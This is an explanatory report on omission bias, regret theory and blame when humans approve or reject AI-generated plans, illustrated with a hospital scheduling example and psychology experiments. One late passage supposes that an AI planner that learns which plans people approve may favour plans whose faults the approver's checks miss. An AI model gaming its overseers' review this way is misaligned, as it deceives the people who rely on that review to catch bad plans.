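# Omission Bias and Anticipated Regret in Decisions to Approve or Reject AI Plans

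## The approver's choice and the terms used to describe it

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm that someone causes by acting as worse than equal harm that someone lets happen, or to choose inaction even when its expected outcome is worse. Psychologists have studied it since around 1990, mostly through hypothetical questions about vaccines, investments and sporting rivals. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now draft plans that a person has to approve. Someone who fears the harm from approving a plan more than the harm from rejecting it may reject plans that would have done good.

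Suppose an AI system at a hospital proposes a new schedule for the operating theatres. It forecasts that four hundred patients would have their operations sooner, while sixty patients with routine cases would wait some weeks longer, and two or three of those sixty might get worse in that time. A manager must approve or refuse the plan, and the old schedule stays in force until she approves it. She is the approver, the person whose consent the plan needs to go ahead.

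The approver's decision has four possible outcomes. Whether it was right depends on the information she had at the time, so a good decision can still have a bad outcome.

| | She approves | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan deserved approval** | Right approval. The shorter waits appear in the hospital's figures, and so does any patient whom the delay harmed. | Wrongful refusal. The old waits go on, and nobody can say which patients the plan would have helped. |
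| **The plan deserved refusal** | Wrongful approval. The harm usually comes to light, though luck may hide it. | Right refusal. The harm never happens, and nobody can show that it would have. |

After a refusal, the approver has very little evidence to check the decision against. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses the usual example of bail. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on release. The hospital manager's decision is somewhat easier to check, because the manager could try the plan in one theatre or watch a neighbouring hospital that adopted it. Without such a comparison, a patient harmed by a wrongful refusal cannot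 be distinguished from any other patient on a waiting list.

Approval exposes her to blame in a different way. Suppose she is right to approve, but one of the sixty dies. Her colleagues see a death linked to her decision, which can look exactly like a wrongful approval, and to clear her they would have to reconstruct what she knew beforehand.

### Judging others and choosing for oneself

Researchers have used "omission bias" to mean two different things, one of which is a judgment about somebody else. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people scenarios with two options, an omission (not acting when one could have) and a commission (acting), and held intentions, motives and consequences constant. Subjects often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, or as a less bad decision, than the harmful commission. In one scenario, a tennis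 player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He can recommend a dish that will make his opponent sick, or say nothing while his opponent orders it himself. Subjects thought worse of him when he recommended the dish.

"Omission bias" also describes a person's own choice between acting and not acting. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, describe an earlier study of theirs in which a disease would kill 10 children in 10,000 and a vaccine would kill 5 in 10,000 or fewer. Many subjects still preferred not to vaccinate. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, propose keeping the name "omission bias" for this kind of choice and calling the judgment about others the "action principle of harm". They note that the vaccination studies have been criticized, but see wide support for the effect elsewhere.

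People's preference for omissions and their leniency towards other people's omissions can have different causes. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, point out that anticipated regret, the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly, could explain why people avoid acting but can hardly explain why they go easy on others who do the same. Doubt about what someone intended could explain the leniency, but not the preference, because people know their own intentions. They propose that people choose omissions when a bystander can punish them because they know bystanders forgive omissions more readily than actions.

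In one experiment, a player called the owner had a dollar, and another called the taker had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of it. If time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, which was worse for both than if the taker had taken 90 cents. When no punishment was possible, 28% of takers let time run out. When a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker, 51% did. Takers were right to expect a lighter punishment for this, as third players deducted about 14 cents for letting time run out and about 21 cents for taking 90 cents. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85-cent outcome only by actively choosing it. Few did, and the threat of punishment made no significant difference.

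DeScioli and colleagues conclude that the preference for omissions is a strategy and that "bias" is the wrong word. For the hospital, the label matters less than the incentive. A manager who refuses a good plan to avoid blame may be reasoning well about her own career, even though the refusal harms her patients. However, the takers in the experiment were taking someone else's money for themselves, with a dollar at stake, which is quite different from deciding on behalf of patients. Also, only bystanders judged the timeout more leniently than the grab; owners thought the two were about equally wrong.

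### Other reasons to say no

An approver may refuse a plan for reasons that look like omission bias to an observer. One is status quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs because it is current, whether or not keeping it requires action. Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people chose an option more often when it was labelled as the current one. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of their scenarios in two experiments, each with about 300 Americans, and found strong support for the bias in three, including a budget allocation and a choice of investments. They also list good reasons for keeping things as they are. Change takes resources, and people usually know more about an arrangement they already live with. The hospital manager may doubt the forecast or dread retraining the theatre staff.

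Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. It could explain status quo bias. If the old schedule is the reference point, the sixty delayed operations count as losses and the four hundred earlier ones as gains, so each delay gets extra weight. But the reference point could just as easily be the result of doing nothing as the current state of things, and Ritov and Baron think their results fit loss aversion only if it is the result of doing nothing. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that the difference between how people judge acts and omissions also depends on the outcome. People always thought worse of an act than of an omission when it led to the worse outcome, but the difference shrank or reversed when it led to the better one.

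The manager might also refuse on principle. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes the dispute. James Rachels argued against the view with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already drowning and lets him die. If Jones is no better than Smith, Rachels says, killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replies that the view concerns justification. Overriding a person's right not to be harmed takes stronger reasons than overriding a right to be helped, and this can be true even if an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die are equally wicked. On Quinn's view, the manager would not be making an error by requiring more of the schedule than a surplus of benefit over harm.

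Ritov and Baron call omission bias irrational because they assume that a decision-maker's goals concern future outcomes. Quinn would reject that assumption. An experiment in which people choose the omission despite its worse expected outcome shows that they do not decide by outcomes alone, but calling this a mistake requires a further argument that they should.

One partial way to tell principle from bias is for the hospital to change only which answer requires a click, leaving the patients and their risks the same. If the manager's answer then changes, a principle about harm is a less likely explanation, because the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not always match the distinction between moving and keeping still. For example, a benefactor who phones his attorney to cancel a payment, and so lets a child starve, arguably allows the death by acting, though philosophers disagree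 about such cases. A principle might still explain the manager's change if she thinks the click changes what she herself is doing.

### Which answer counts as doing nothing

Whether approving or rejecting a plan is the omission depends on the default, which is what happens if the approver does nothing. Refusal is often the omission and approval the act, although clicking "reject" is also an act. Some plans run unless somebody vetoes them, and in those cases the omission is to let them run.

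Ritov and Baron tried to separate inaction from the status quo, which earlier studies had not distinguished. Twenty undergraduates read about four investors, each of whom would have been $1,200 better off with the other choice. Paul considered switching shares but kept the ones he had. George switched. Frank's investment manager asked whether he would object to a switch, and Frank let it happen. Henry heard the same question, objected, and kept his shares. The students ranked the four by how bad each would feel, then did the same for four more stories with this structure, about a flight, a course, a job and a cab ride. The person in Henry's position ranked worst in all five stories. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (least bad), the average ranks were about 1.5 for people in Henry's position, 2.0 for those in George's, 2.1 for those in Frank's and 3.4 for those in Paul's.

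Henry is like an approver who vetoed a plan that would otherwise have run. His situation stayed the same, so his regret seems to come from having acted. Paul, who did nothing, feels less regret, but nobody had made him an offer. Ritov and Baron suggest that an explicit offer makes the other answer easy to imagine. An approver always has an explicit offer, so inaction may spare her less regret than it spared Paul. The experiment doesn't test the hospital manager's case, because none of the four investors received a request that needed his consent and let it lapse.

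In two further experiments, subjects made their own choices. In the first, 50 subjects made choices about student loans, library rules, bank accounts and other matters, in versions that varied which option was current and which needed action. When a subject chose differently in two versions that differed only in which option needed action, 72% of these conflicts favoured inaction. When only the status quo differed, 51% favoured it, no better than chance. In the second, 25 subjects were told that their current option would change unless they objected. On average, they failed to object in 27% of the cases in which they had earlier preferred the current option, but objected in only 10% of the cases in which they had earlier preferred the new one. The samples were small and the decisions imaginary, but all three results are consistent with a bias toward inaction rather than toward the status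 quo.

Subjects recorded "no action" by pressing the space bar, so every answer took a keystroke and only the description made one of them an omission. An approver might therefore feel that clicking a button marked "reject" leaves things alone. Ritov and Baron recommend requiring a decision either way as a neutral arrangement, but where both options needed an act, 62% of the conflicting choices favoured the status quo. A screen that forces the manager to press either "approve" or "reject" may still bias her towards the old schedule.

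This bias can also change with circumstances. Feldman and colleagues stress that inaction is not always the normal course. After an earlier loss, people expect some response, and they may then regret inaction more than action. If patients had died on the old waiting list last month, the manager might feel safer changing the schedule. Action bias is the general term for a preference for acting when doing nothing would be at least as good.

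### Where AI systems ask for approval

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has described an "open agency model" for organising AI work, in which this choice comes up constantly. He contrasts it with a single AI agent that makes its own plans in private and carries them out. In an open agency, some systems generate a range of plans for a stated goal, and others criticise and compare the plans and help people choose among them. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in steps, each with a budget and a time limit, while separate monitors report on the results and guide revisions. In Drexler's small-scale example, an AI system proposes travel itineraries, the traveller picks one, and the system makes the bookings.

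Drexler specifies roles but not which systems fill them, so one very capable model could in principle fill several. He also expects most proposals to be discarded, and calls poorly explained plans "good candidates for rejection". If the hospital manager has five schedules to choose from, she loses nothing by refusing four of them as long as she accepts the best. The worry about omission bias applies when she refuses all five, or when she has only one plan to approve or reject.

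Designers of AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools, use the word "approver" more narrowly. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent works alone and returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. An observer has only an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts in-house AI agents by risk, uses the same five levels.

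One agent can thus present its user with two opposite defaults. Actions on the approval list don't happen if she does nothing, while all others go ahead unless she intervenes. At the observer level, she must always act to stop the agent. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer chooses an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and the default is part of that choice. They also worry about users who approve requests without checking them. Approval fatigue, the decline of scrutiny after many requests, can lead to this, as can automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Either could outweigh a reluctance to approve, so how often people approve agents' requests has to be observed.

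### The hypothesis in four premises

The claim that human approvers will turn down beneficial AI plans out of fear of regret or blame depends on four premises:

1. People judge harm from an approved plan more harshly than equal harm from a refusal.
2. Approvers foresee this, as blame from others or as regret of their own.
3. The prospect changes what they decide.
4. The plans they refuse for this reason are often good ones.

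All four premises have to hold under the default that the approver actually faces. Where plans run unless vetoed, the same psychology would produce wrongful approvals. The premise about harsher judgment may also be weaker for people in charge of others, such as a hospital manager who is responsible for everyone on both lists. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which subjects favoured acting over not acting when they saw the decision-maker as responsible for those affected.

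The dollar game gives some support to the premises about foresight and changed decisions, but the experimenters had fixed its payoffs so that the omission left both players worse off. Refusing an AI system's plan may not leave anyone worse off, because nobody has fixed the plan's payoffs. If most of the plans are poor, a tendency to refuse them does little harm and may even offset automation bias. Measuring the harm requires learning what the refused plans would have done, through an experiment with known outcomes, a trial of plans that approvers turned down, or a comparison with a place where such plans were approved.

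## Theory: how regret and blame change an approval decision

Regret theory is the main formal account of how fear of regret can change a choice. David Bell published one version in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published another the same year. Both versions responded to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, in which a person rates every possible outcome, weights each rating by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. That theory assumes that an outcome is worth the same whatever the other option would have brought. Bell drops this assumption in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Someone who learns that another option would have turned out better can feel regret in addition to any financial loss, and may be willing to earn less to avoid that regret.

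### The outcome of the option not taken

Loomes and Sugden's formula gives the value of ending up with outcome x when the other option would have led to y:

value = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

Here u(x) is what x would be worth to someone who received it without having chosen it. The regret term R is zero when the two outcomes are equally good, negative when y is better (regret) and positive when y is worse (Loomes and Sugden call this rejoicing). The person weights the value for each way events could go by its probability and takes the option with the higher total.

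Suppose the hospital manager's plan will bring either a harm worth 200, with probability p, or a benefit worth 100, and that refusing it leaves things at zero. (These numbers are hypothetical.) Without regret, the plan is worth approving as long as p is below one third. A simple way to add regret is to leave out rejoicing and subtract one extra point from the manager's outcome for every point by which the other option would have done better.

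If she will learn the plan's true result whichever way she decides, this regret doesn't change her decision. Approving a harmful plan now costs her 400 instead of 200, and refusing a good one costs her 100 instead of nothing. The gap between her two options doubles in both cases, so she still switches at 33.3%. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) points out a basic result of the theory, that for a person choosing alone, regret theory predicts the same choices as expected utility theory if regret grows in proportion to the shortfall. Regret has to grow faster than the shortfall to matter here. If it equals the squared shortfall divided by 100, the harm brings 400 points of regret and the missed benefit only 100, and the manager stops approving at 25%.

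In some cases, nobody will learn what a refused plan would have done. Bell took up such cases a year later, in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*. If the manager feels no regret over results she never sees, refusing brings her neither loss nor regret, while approving still exposes her to 400 points of loss and regret. Even with simple proportional regret, she now stops approving at 20%. If each point of shortfall causes her three points of regret instead of one, she stops at about 11%. She avoids regret, but the patients whom the refused plans would have helped go without that help. By the same reasoning, *Avoiding regret in decisions with feedback* (1995) predicts that people will choose a sure thing over a gamble more often when they expect never to learn how the gamble turned out.

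However, a person can regret something she never saw. Battigalli and colleagues define regret as the gap between what someone gets and what she believes she would have got by choosing differently. A manager who refuses a plan with a 5% risk of harm knows that it would probably have gone well. If she measures her regret against the plan's expected value, she approves plans with a risk of up to 25% in the proportional case, and no amount of extra regret lowers that limit below 20%. Not knowing how a refused plan would have turned out then protects her from regret only partly. Hiding the outcome may even increase regret. Participants in *The One That Got Away* were more likely to feel regret when the forgone outcome stayed hidden, which the paper attributes to people overestimating the option they almost chose. That study concerned choices among many alternatives, so it may apply better to a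 manager choosing among five schedules than to one deciding on a single plan. *Regret Theory and Risk Attitudes*, another experiment, found that most people were averse to regret but did not take the risks that the theory predicts.

In these models, not learning how the other option would have turned out protects the chooser from regret, which can favour acceptance as well as refusal. Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with a job applicant, Bob, who has an offer from an agency and asks for more time. The probability that he could get a better job elsewhere is between 3/4 and 6/7. If the agency gives him time, he will end up with the best job available. If it doesn't, he must accept or reject the offer without knowing whether he could get a better one. The agency would most like him to accept now, but would rather wait than lose him. If Bob dislikes regret enough and will later find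 out whether the better job existed, he would reject the offer if he had to decide now, so the agency gives him more time. If he will never find out, he would accept the offer at the same salaries and probabilities, so the agency denies him the extension.

An AI developer who wants approvals could also expose the manager to regret for refusing, by sending a monthly report on what the refused plans would have achieved. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) describes a similar practice in the Dutch postcode lottery. The ticket number is the player's postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket find out from their neighbours that they would have won. Unlike the winning postcode, which is a fact, the report on a refused plan would be the developer's own estimate.

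Results from a neighbouring hospital would be better evidence. But Battigalli and colleagues note that someone who dwells on what might have happened has to decide whether chance events would have turned out the same way. The manager could learn something about the schedule's risks from a death at the other hospital, but it wouldn't show that one of her own patients would have died.

The timing of the harm matters too. One of their examples is a person who cares about global warming but will die before the consequences arrive. Similarly, an approver who changes jobs before a plan causes harm may never learn that she should have refused it, but if she does refuse it, the people who wanted it will complain this week.

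Bell thought that including regret might make expected utility theory a more convincing guide to how people ought to decide. This is reasonable for someone investing her own savings, since she feels the regret and bears any losses from trying to avoid it. It is harder to accept when a manager avoids regret by making choices that leave patients worse off.

### Norm theory

Regret theory does not explain which alternatives come to a person's mind. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed an explanation in 1986, which they called norm theory. People compare an event with what they consider normal, and they can more easily imagine an unusual event having gone normally than a normal event having gone differently. The more easily they can picture an alternative that would have prevented a bad outcome, the stronger their regret.

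*What is normal?* (Feldman, 2019) describes how Kahneman and Miller applied norm theory to a story that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1982. In the story, Paul keeps his shares and George switches his. Both men are also among the four investors in Ritov and Baron's study. Of 138 people, 92% thought George would feel more regret than Paul. Norm theory explains this result by assuming that inaction is normal for an investor, so George can easily imagine having left his shares alone.

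In Kahneman and Miller's hitchhiker scenario, respondents expected one man to feel more regret and the other to receive more blame. Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr. Smith often does. Each gave a man a ride and was robbed. Of the respondents, 88% said Jones would feel greater regret, but 77% said Smith would receive the most severe criticism from others. By analogy, if an approved AI plan went wrong, a manager who rarely approves such plans would feel more regret than one who approves them every day, but the daily approver might receive more blame.

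Kahneman and Miller left the meaning of "normal" unclear. Feldman distinguishes three meanings: what the person usually does, what others expect of someone in that role or situation, and what most people in the society or organisation do. If inaction brings less regret than action only because it is normal, making action normal should weaken or reverse that difference.

In his first experiment, 231 undergraduates in Hong Kong imagined a society that valued either action or inaction. They then read about two football coaches in that society. Both coaches had won their last match 4–0, or both had lost it 4–0, so that people would expect changes. One coach then replaced three players and the other replaced nobody, and both lost the next match 3–0. The students rated who would feel more regret, from 1 (definitely the coach who changed nothing) to 6 (definitely the coach who made changes). Each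 factor alone weakened the usual result. When the society valued action and the coaches had just lost, the average fell to 2.81, significantly below the midpoint of 3.5, so the students expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing. Three further experiments, the last of them preregistered with 403 participants, added past behaviour. Any two of the three kinds of normality reversed the usual result, and all three together had the largest effect.

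These ratings measure how imaginary people would feel, not how managers decide, but they give a reason to expect behaviour to differ between workplaces. In a hospital trying its first AI schedule, approving it is the unusual act. For a programmer who has already accepted forty of an AI agent's requests that day, refusing the next one is unusual. If the refusal delays the work needlessly, it is also the act that is easiest to imagine undoing. Norm theory therefore predicts reluctance to approve in the hospital and possibly reluctance to refuse in the programmer's case.

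### Credit, blame and the approval threshold

Blame comes from other people, who can judge only on the evidence they have. An illustration made for this report, again with invented numbers, shows how far this could move an approver's decision away from the right one.

Take the same plan, with a benefit B = 100 or, with probability p, a harm H = 200. The approver gets a share c of the credit for the benefit if the plan works, and a share b of the blame for the harm if it doesn't. If she refuses, she gets a share m of the blame for the benefit that was lost. Suppose for the moment that she cares about nothing else. Approving is then worth (1 − p)cB − pbH to her, and refusing costs her (1 − p)mB. Approval pays when

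(1 − p)(c + m)B > pbH

Suppose the approver takes the full blame for harm (b = 1), while her credit for benefits and her blame for missing them together equal only a twentieth of the benefits' value (c + m = 0.05). She then refuses any plan whose probability of harm, p, is above 2.4%, although plans are worth approving up to 33.3%. At p = 5%, a plan has an expected net value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85, but she refuses it because she expects 10 points of blame for harm and only 4.75 points of credit and avoided blame.

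Only the ratio of c + m to b affects where she stops. The table gives some other values. Its last column compares the total value of the plans she approves with the most that any approver could achieve, assuming that p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%.

| Credit and blame for benefits (c + m) | Blame for harm (b) | She approves up to | Share of the achievable value |
|---|---|---|---|
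| 0.05 | 1 | 2.4% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 9.1% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 84% |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |

The gap closes when she answers for lost benefits as fully as for harm. It reverses when she answers for lost benefits more fully than for harm, as in the last row, where she would approve a plan with p = 40% and an expected net loss of 20. Moving halfway to equal treatment recovers most of the value, because the plans with the smallest risks are worth the most. For the plan with a 5% risk, raising c + m from 0.05 to about 0.106 would be enough for her to approve it.

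m is probably small for most refusals, since nobody can identify the patients whom a refused plan would have helped. Drug regulators have the same problem with patients who die waiting for a medicine. A pilot in one theatre or a colleague who keeps asking what happened to the new schedule would raise m. The formula also leaves out credit for the harm that a correct refusal prevents. Including it would make refusal more attractive, but such credit is hard to earn because the harm never happens.

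The weakest assumption is that the manager cares only about credit and blame. If she also cares about the patients, and gives the plan's actual benefits and harms a weight w, she approves when (1 − p)(w + c + m)B > p(w + b)H. With w = 1, she approves plans with a risk of up to 20.8%, even under the lopsided incentives in the table's first row. A weight of just over 0.06 is enough for her to approve the plan with the 5% risk, so she would have to be almost indifferent to her patients to refuse it, unless the personal consequences are far larger than the illustration assumes. With w = 1, she would refuse it only if blame weighed at least about nine times as much as the harm itself. That isn't absurd for someone who could lose her career over a single death, but it's a much stronger claim than that blame outweighs credit.

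An approver may also be able to pass some of the blame, or some of her own regret, to whoever proposed the plan. Vravosinos models this in games between two players. In one of them, the stag hunt, each player chooses "stag" or "hare". If both choose stag, each gets 1. Hare always pays 0, and a player who chooses stag alone loses some amount, say 1. That player will regret not choosing hare, but can point out that the other would have gained by choosing stag as well. Vravosinos's formula for regret is

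regret = α × (best − [β × blame payoff + (1 − β) × actual])

or zero if this is negative. "Best" is what the player could have had by answering the other's move correctly, which here is 0. "Actual" is what the player got, −1. The "blame payoff" is what the player would have had if the other had pursued their own interest properly, which is 1. The strength of regret is α, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the player shifts the blame. With β = 0, the regret is α. With β = 0.25 it is half that, and with β = 0.5 it disappears. A player who chose hare while the other chose stag has no such excuse.

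Vravosinos also ran an experiment in which people who blamed the other player more, in survey questions about quite different games, were more likely to choose stag. Bolton and colleagues found in 2016 that people choose stag more readily with a human partner than when a computer picks the partner's move at random. Vravosinos explains this finding by the fact that people can't blame the computer.

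If approvers see an AI system the way those players saw the computer, they would feel all the regret for a bad plan themselves, and would approve fewer plans than if a colleague had proposed them. But a computer that picks at random can't make an avoidable mistake, whereas an AI planner can, and its developer might have prevented it, so an approver may well blame the planner or the developer. That would lower b and raise the number of approvals, including wrongful ones.

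### A physician deciding whether to use AI

The law can set b and m directly. Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a physician who must choose between a standard and a nonstandard treatment, and who first decides whether to consult an AI system. In their motivating example, most patients need the standard dose of a cancer drug and some need a much higher one. The AI system gives an informative but imperfect signal about which treatment suits the patient. The physician earns a fee for using it, may earn more from the nonstandard treatment, and may be liable if the patient is harmed.

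Dai and Singh compare two sets of liability rules. Under the prevailing rules, the standard of care does not change, and the AI signal is only evidence. Under the emerging rules, which some people in medical AI favour, the AI signal becomes the standard of care.

| The AI system recommends | The physician prescribes | Liable for harm under the prevailing rules? | Liable for harm under the emerging rules? |
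|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Nonstandard | Yes, more than without AI | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Standard | No | Yes |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | Yes, less than without AI | No |

Under the prevailing rules, the standard treatment is the physician's equivalent of the hospital manager's refusal. A physician who ignores a correct recommendation for the higher dose is not liable for the resulting harm, so m is zero if only legal liability counts.

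Dai and Singh find that physicians may use the system when they are nearly certain and avoid it when they are most unsure. A physician who is nearly certain can switch the system on, collect the fee and ignore the signal, because it is unlikely to contradict her. As her uncertainty grows, the signal becomes more likely to contradict her. If she still intends to follow her own judgment, she is safer without the signal, because a patient's lawyer could show in court that she ignored a warning. A more accurate system can make this worse, because ignoring a more accurate signal increases her expected liability.

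Physicians also don't use the system for some patients it could have helped. They prescribe the standard treatment without consulting it when the nonstandard one earns very little extra. They prescribe the nonstandard treatment without consulting it when that treatment earns so much extra that the money outweighs the liability.

An approver who fears blame can also choose never to request the plan, an option that the threshold formula leaves out. For example, a hospital manager might approve every AI schedule she sees because she asks for one only when she already knows what she wants. Her approval rate would look excellent, but it would not include the times she avoided asking.

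The emerging rules address this by making the physician liable for refusing a correct recommendation, which raises m, and freeing her from liability whenever she follows the system, which reduces b to zero. In the threshold formula, an approver with b = 0 and a positive m approves everything, however risky. A real physician would still care about the patient. In Dai and Singh's model, which is more complex than the formula, moving to the emerging rules reduces underuse for some patients and increases it for others, and the same is true of overuse. Dai and Singh also find that overuse falls if the insurer pays for the AI system only when the physician follows its recommendation.

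Dai and Singh present their model as a first attempt. Its results follow from assumptions about fees and liability, without data on what physicians do. The fee drives the overuse of AI in near-certain cases, so that result would not apply to a manager on a fixed salary, but the worry about creating evidence against oneself seems more general.

### When refusing is the right decision

An approver with no fear of regret or blame would still refuse some plans that look good on paper, partly because waiting can bring better information. In a 1974 analysis of whether to develop natural land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a planner who expects better information should count the benefits of an irreversible project at less than their expected value, because going ahead gives up the chance to use that information. This holds even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

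Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 20% in the earlier illustration. The plan's expected net value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, which is positive, so it passes a simple expected-value test. Now suppose a month's pilot would reveal for certain whether the plan is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 100 to 90. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, because the manager can drop the plan if the pilot shows it is harmful. This is more than 40, so she should refuse the plan today and run the pilot. Even for the plan with a 5% risk, a pilot is worth running if it reduces the benefit by less than about 10.5 points.

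If the harm were reversible, so that the manager could cancel the schedule at the first sign of trouble and limit the damage to 10 points, approving at once would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78, which is more than waiting is worth. The argument for waiting also fails if nobody runs the pilot, because the manager gives up a month of benefits and learns nothing. Waiting can itself do irreversible harm, since some patients on the old list may die during that month.

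Another good reason to refuse a plan is that its forecast is likely to be too high if an AI system chose it from many candidates. Suppose the system drafts a hundred plans, all worth nothing, and its forecasts of their value contain random errors with a standard deviation of 50. If it submits the plan with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 125 on average. This happens even without any deception and even if each forecast is unbiased, because picking the highest forecast favors overestimates. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. An approver who knows about it should mark down every forecast she receives, and by more when the system searched through more plans or its forecasts are noisier.

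She should be even more wary if the system has learned from past decisions which plans people approve, because its search will then favour both good plans and plans whose faults her usual checks miss. Separate systems that criticise the plans, as in Drexler's open agency model, would help to the extent that they make different mistakes from the planner.

In the illustration, refusing the plan with a stated 5% risk of harm looked clearly wrong because we assumed the 5% was accurate. If the manager has reason to think submitted plans are seven times as risky as forecast, the risk is 35%, the expected net value is −5, and she is right to refuse.

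A high refusal rate therefore does not by itself prove bias. If nine plans in ten deserve refusal, a perfect approver refuses nine in ten, and one who fears blame might refuse just as many. The hospital could tell them apart by changing who takes the blame while keeping the plans the same. For instance, its board could take formal responsibility for any harm from an approved schedule. A manager who feared for her job would then approve more of the plans, while one who distrusted the forecasts would keep refusing the same ones.

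## Experiments on how people judge harmful acts and omissions

The threshold calculations were based on the assumption, expressed in invented numbers, that an approver gets more blame for harm from a plan than for benefits lost by refusing it. Psychologists have measured a similar difference by asking people to judge someone who causes a harm and someone who lets the same harm happen.

### The salad dressing and the eyewitness

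The story about the tennis player comes from the first of six experiments by Spranca and colleagues. John West has reached the final of a club tournament, where he will face the professional Ivan Lendl. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. In another, he persuades Ivan to switch to it from a different dressing. In the third, Ivan orders the house dressing himself, and John says nothing, although he knows a warning would stop Ivan. In all three endings, John has the same motive and knowledge, Ivan gets a stomach ache, and John wins.

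Fifty-seven students read all the endings side by side, rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100, and explained their ratings in writing. Thirty-seven (65%) rated his silence as less immoral than either recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect Lyle, the driver who caused it, because he lives in her town. She either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, was at fault, or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated her silence as less immoral than blaming Peter, and none rated it as more immoral. Among students who rated silence and action differently, the gap averaged 28 points and ranged from 1 to 70.

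Many students justified judging John's silence more leniently by saying that it had not caused the stomach ache. Of the 26 who judged his silence more leniently and gave clear answers about causes, 22 said that he played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this was a good reason to judge him more harshly. Of the 15 who made no moral distinction, 9 said his causal role was the same in both cases. Spranca and colleagues reply that what matters in a decision is whether another option would have changed the outcome, and by that test John's silence also made Ivan ill. People could use the same reasoning as the students to excuse the hospital manager. If a patient dies on the old waiting list, the illness is the obvious cause, and few people will think of the schedule she refused.

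A second experiment checked whether subjects had assumed that John meant more harm when he spoke. In the new version, he is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 subjects, 33 said John's intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still thought the recommendation was worse. Across both stories, 12 of 35 subjects judged an act more harshly despite equal intentions. This was about half the earlier share, but several other changes to the procedure could explain the drop. Spranca and colleagues note that most subjects in most of their experiments drew no distinction between acts and omissions.

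### People who mean well

John and Ellen both want someone to come to harm, so they are poor models for a manager who wants to help her patients. Two of the other experiments come closer. In one, a mechanic called Sam sees a train rolling towards some workmen and can switch it to another track, where there are also men. Of 32 subjects, 21 thought worse of Sam for switching the train towards three men than for leaving it on course for three. Subjects disagreed about helpful acts. Ten thought better of him for switching the train from three men to two than for leaving it on course for two, while nine thought worse of him for switching, even though it put fewer men in danger.

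In the other experiment, 48 subjects rated medical decisions from the decision-maker's point of view. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A procedure would prevent that damage but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In half the cases, the two risks were swapped. Subjects took the roles of a physician, a patient and a public health official deciding for many patients. The official's role is the closest to the hospital manager's. The average ratings for that role, on a scale from −100 to 100, were as follows.

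| | When this option had the higher risk (20%) | When this option had the lower risk (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Treating** | −68 | 46 |
| **Doing nothing** | −38 | 62 |

Subjects rated wrongly treating 30 points worse than wrongly doing nothing, and rightly treating about 16 points lower than rightly doing nothing. But when treatment was the safer option, they still rated it 84 points above doing nothing. Across all three roles, only 13% of comparisons favoured doing nothing when it was riskier, and 2% favoured treatment when it was riskier. One subject explained preferring the riskier inaction by saying that after treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred." The extra disapproval of acting led only a minority to rate a worthwhile treatment below doing nothing. It would probably matter more for plans with a small advantage.

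### What would have happened in the person's absence

Spranca and colleagues then looked for the features that make omissions seem more forgivable. In one story, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by making sure that a radio message never arrives. In one ending, he leaves an antenna that already points the wrong way, and in another, he is blocking the antenna with his body and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 subjects thought the second was worse. In two other endings he acts, either by turning the antenna the wrong way or by stepping away from one that works only while he stands beside it. Again, 14 subjects thought the first was worse. In each pair, subjects were more lenient when the message would have been lost even if the soldier had never been there. In a follow-up, this was the only feature that made a significant difference by itself.

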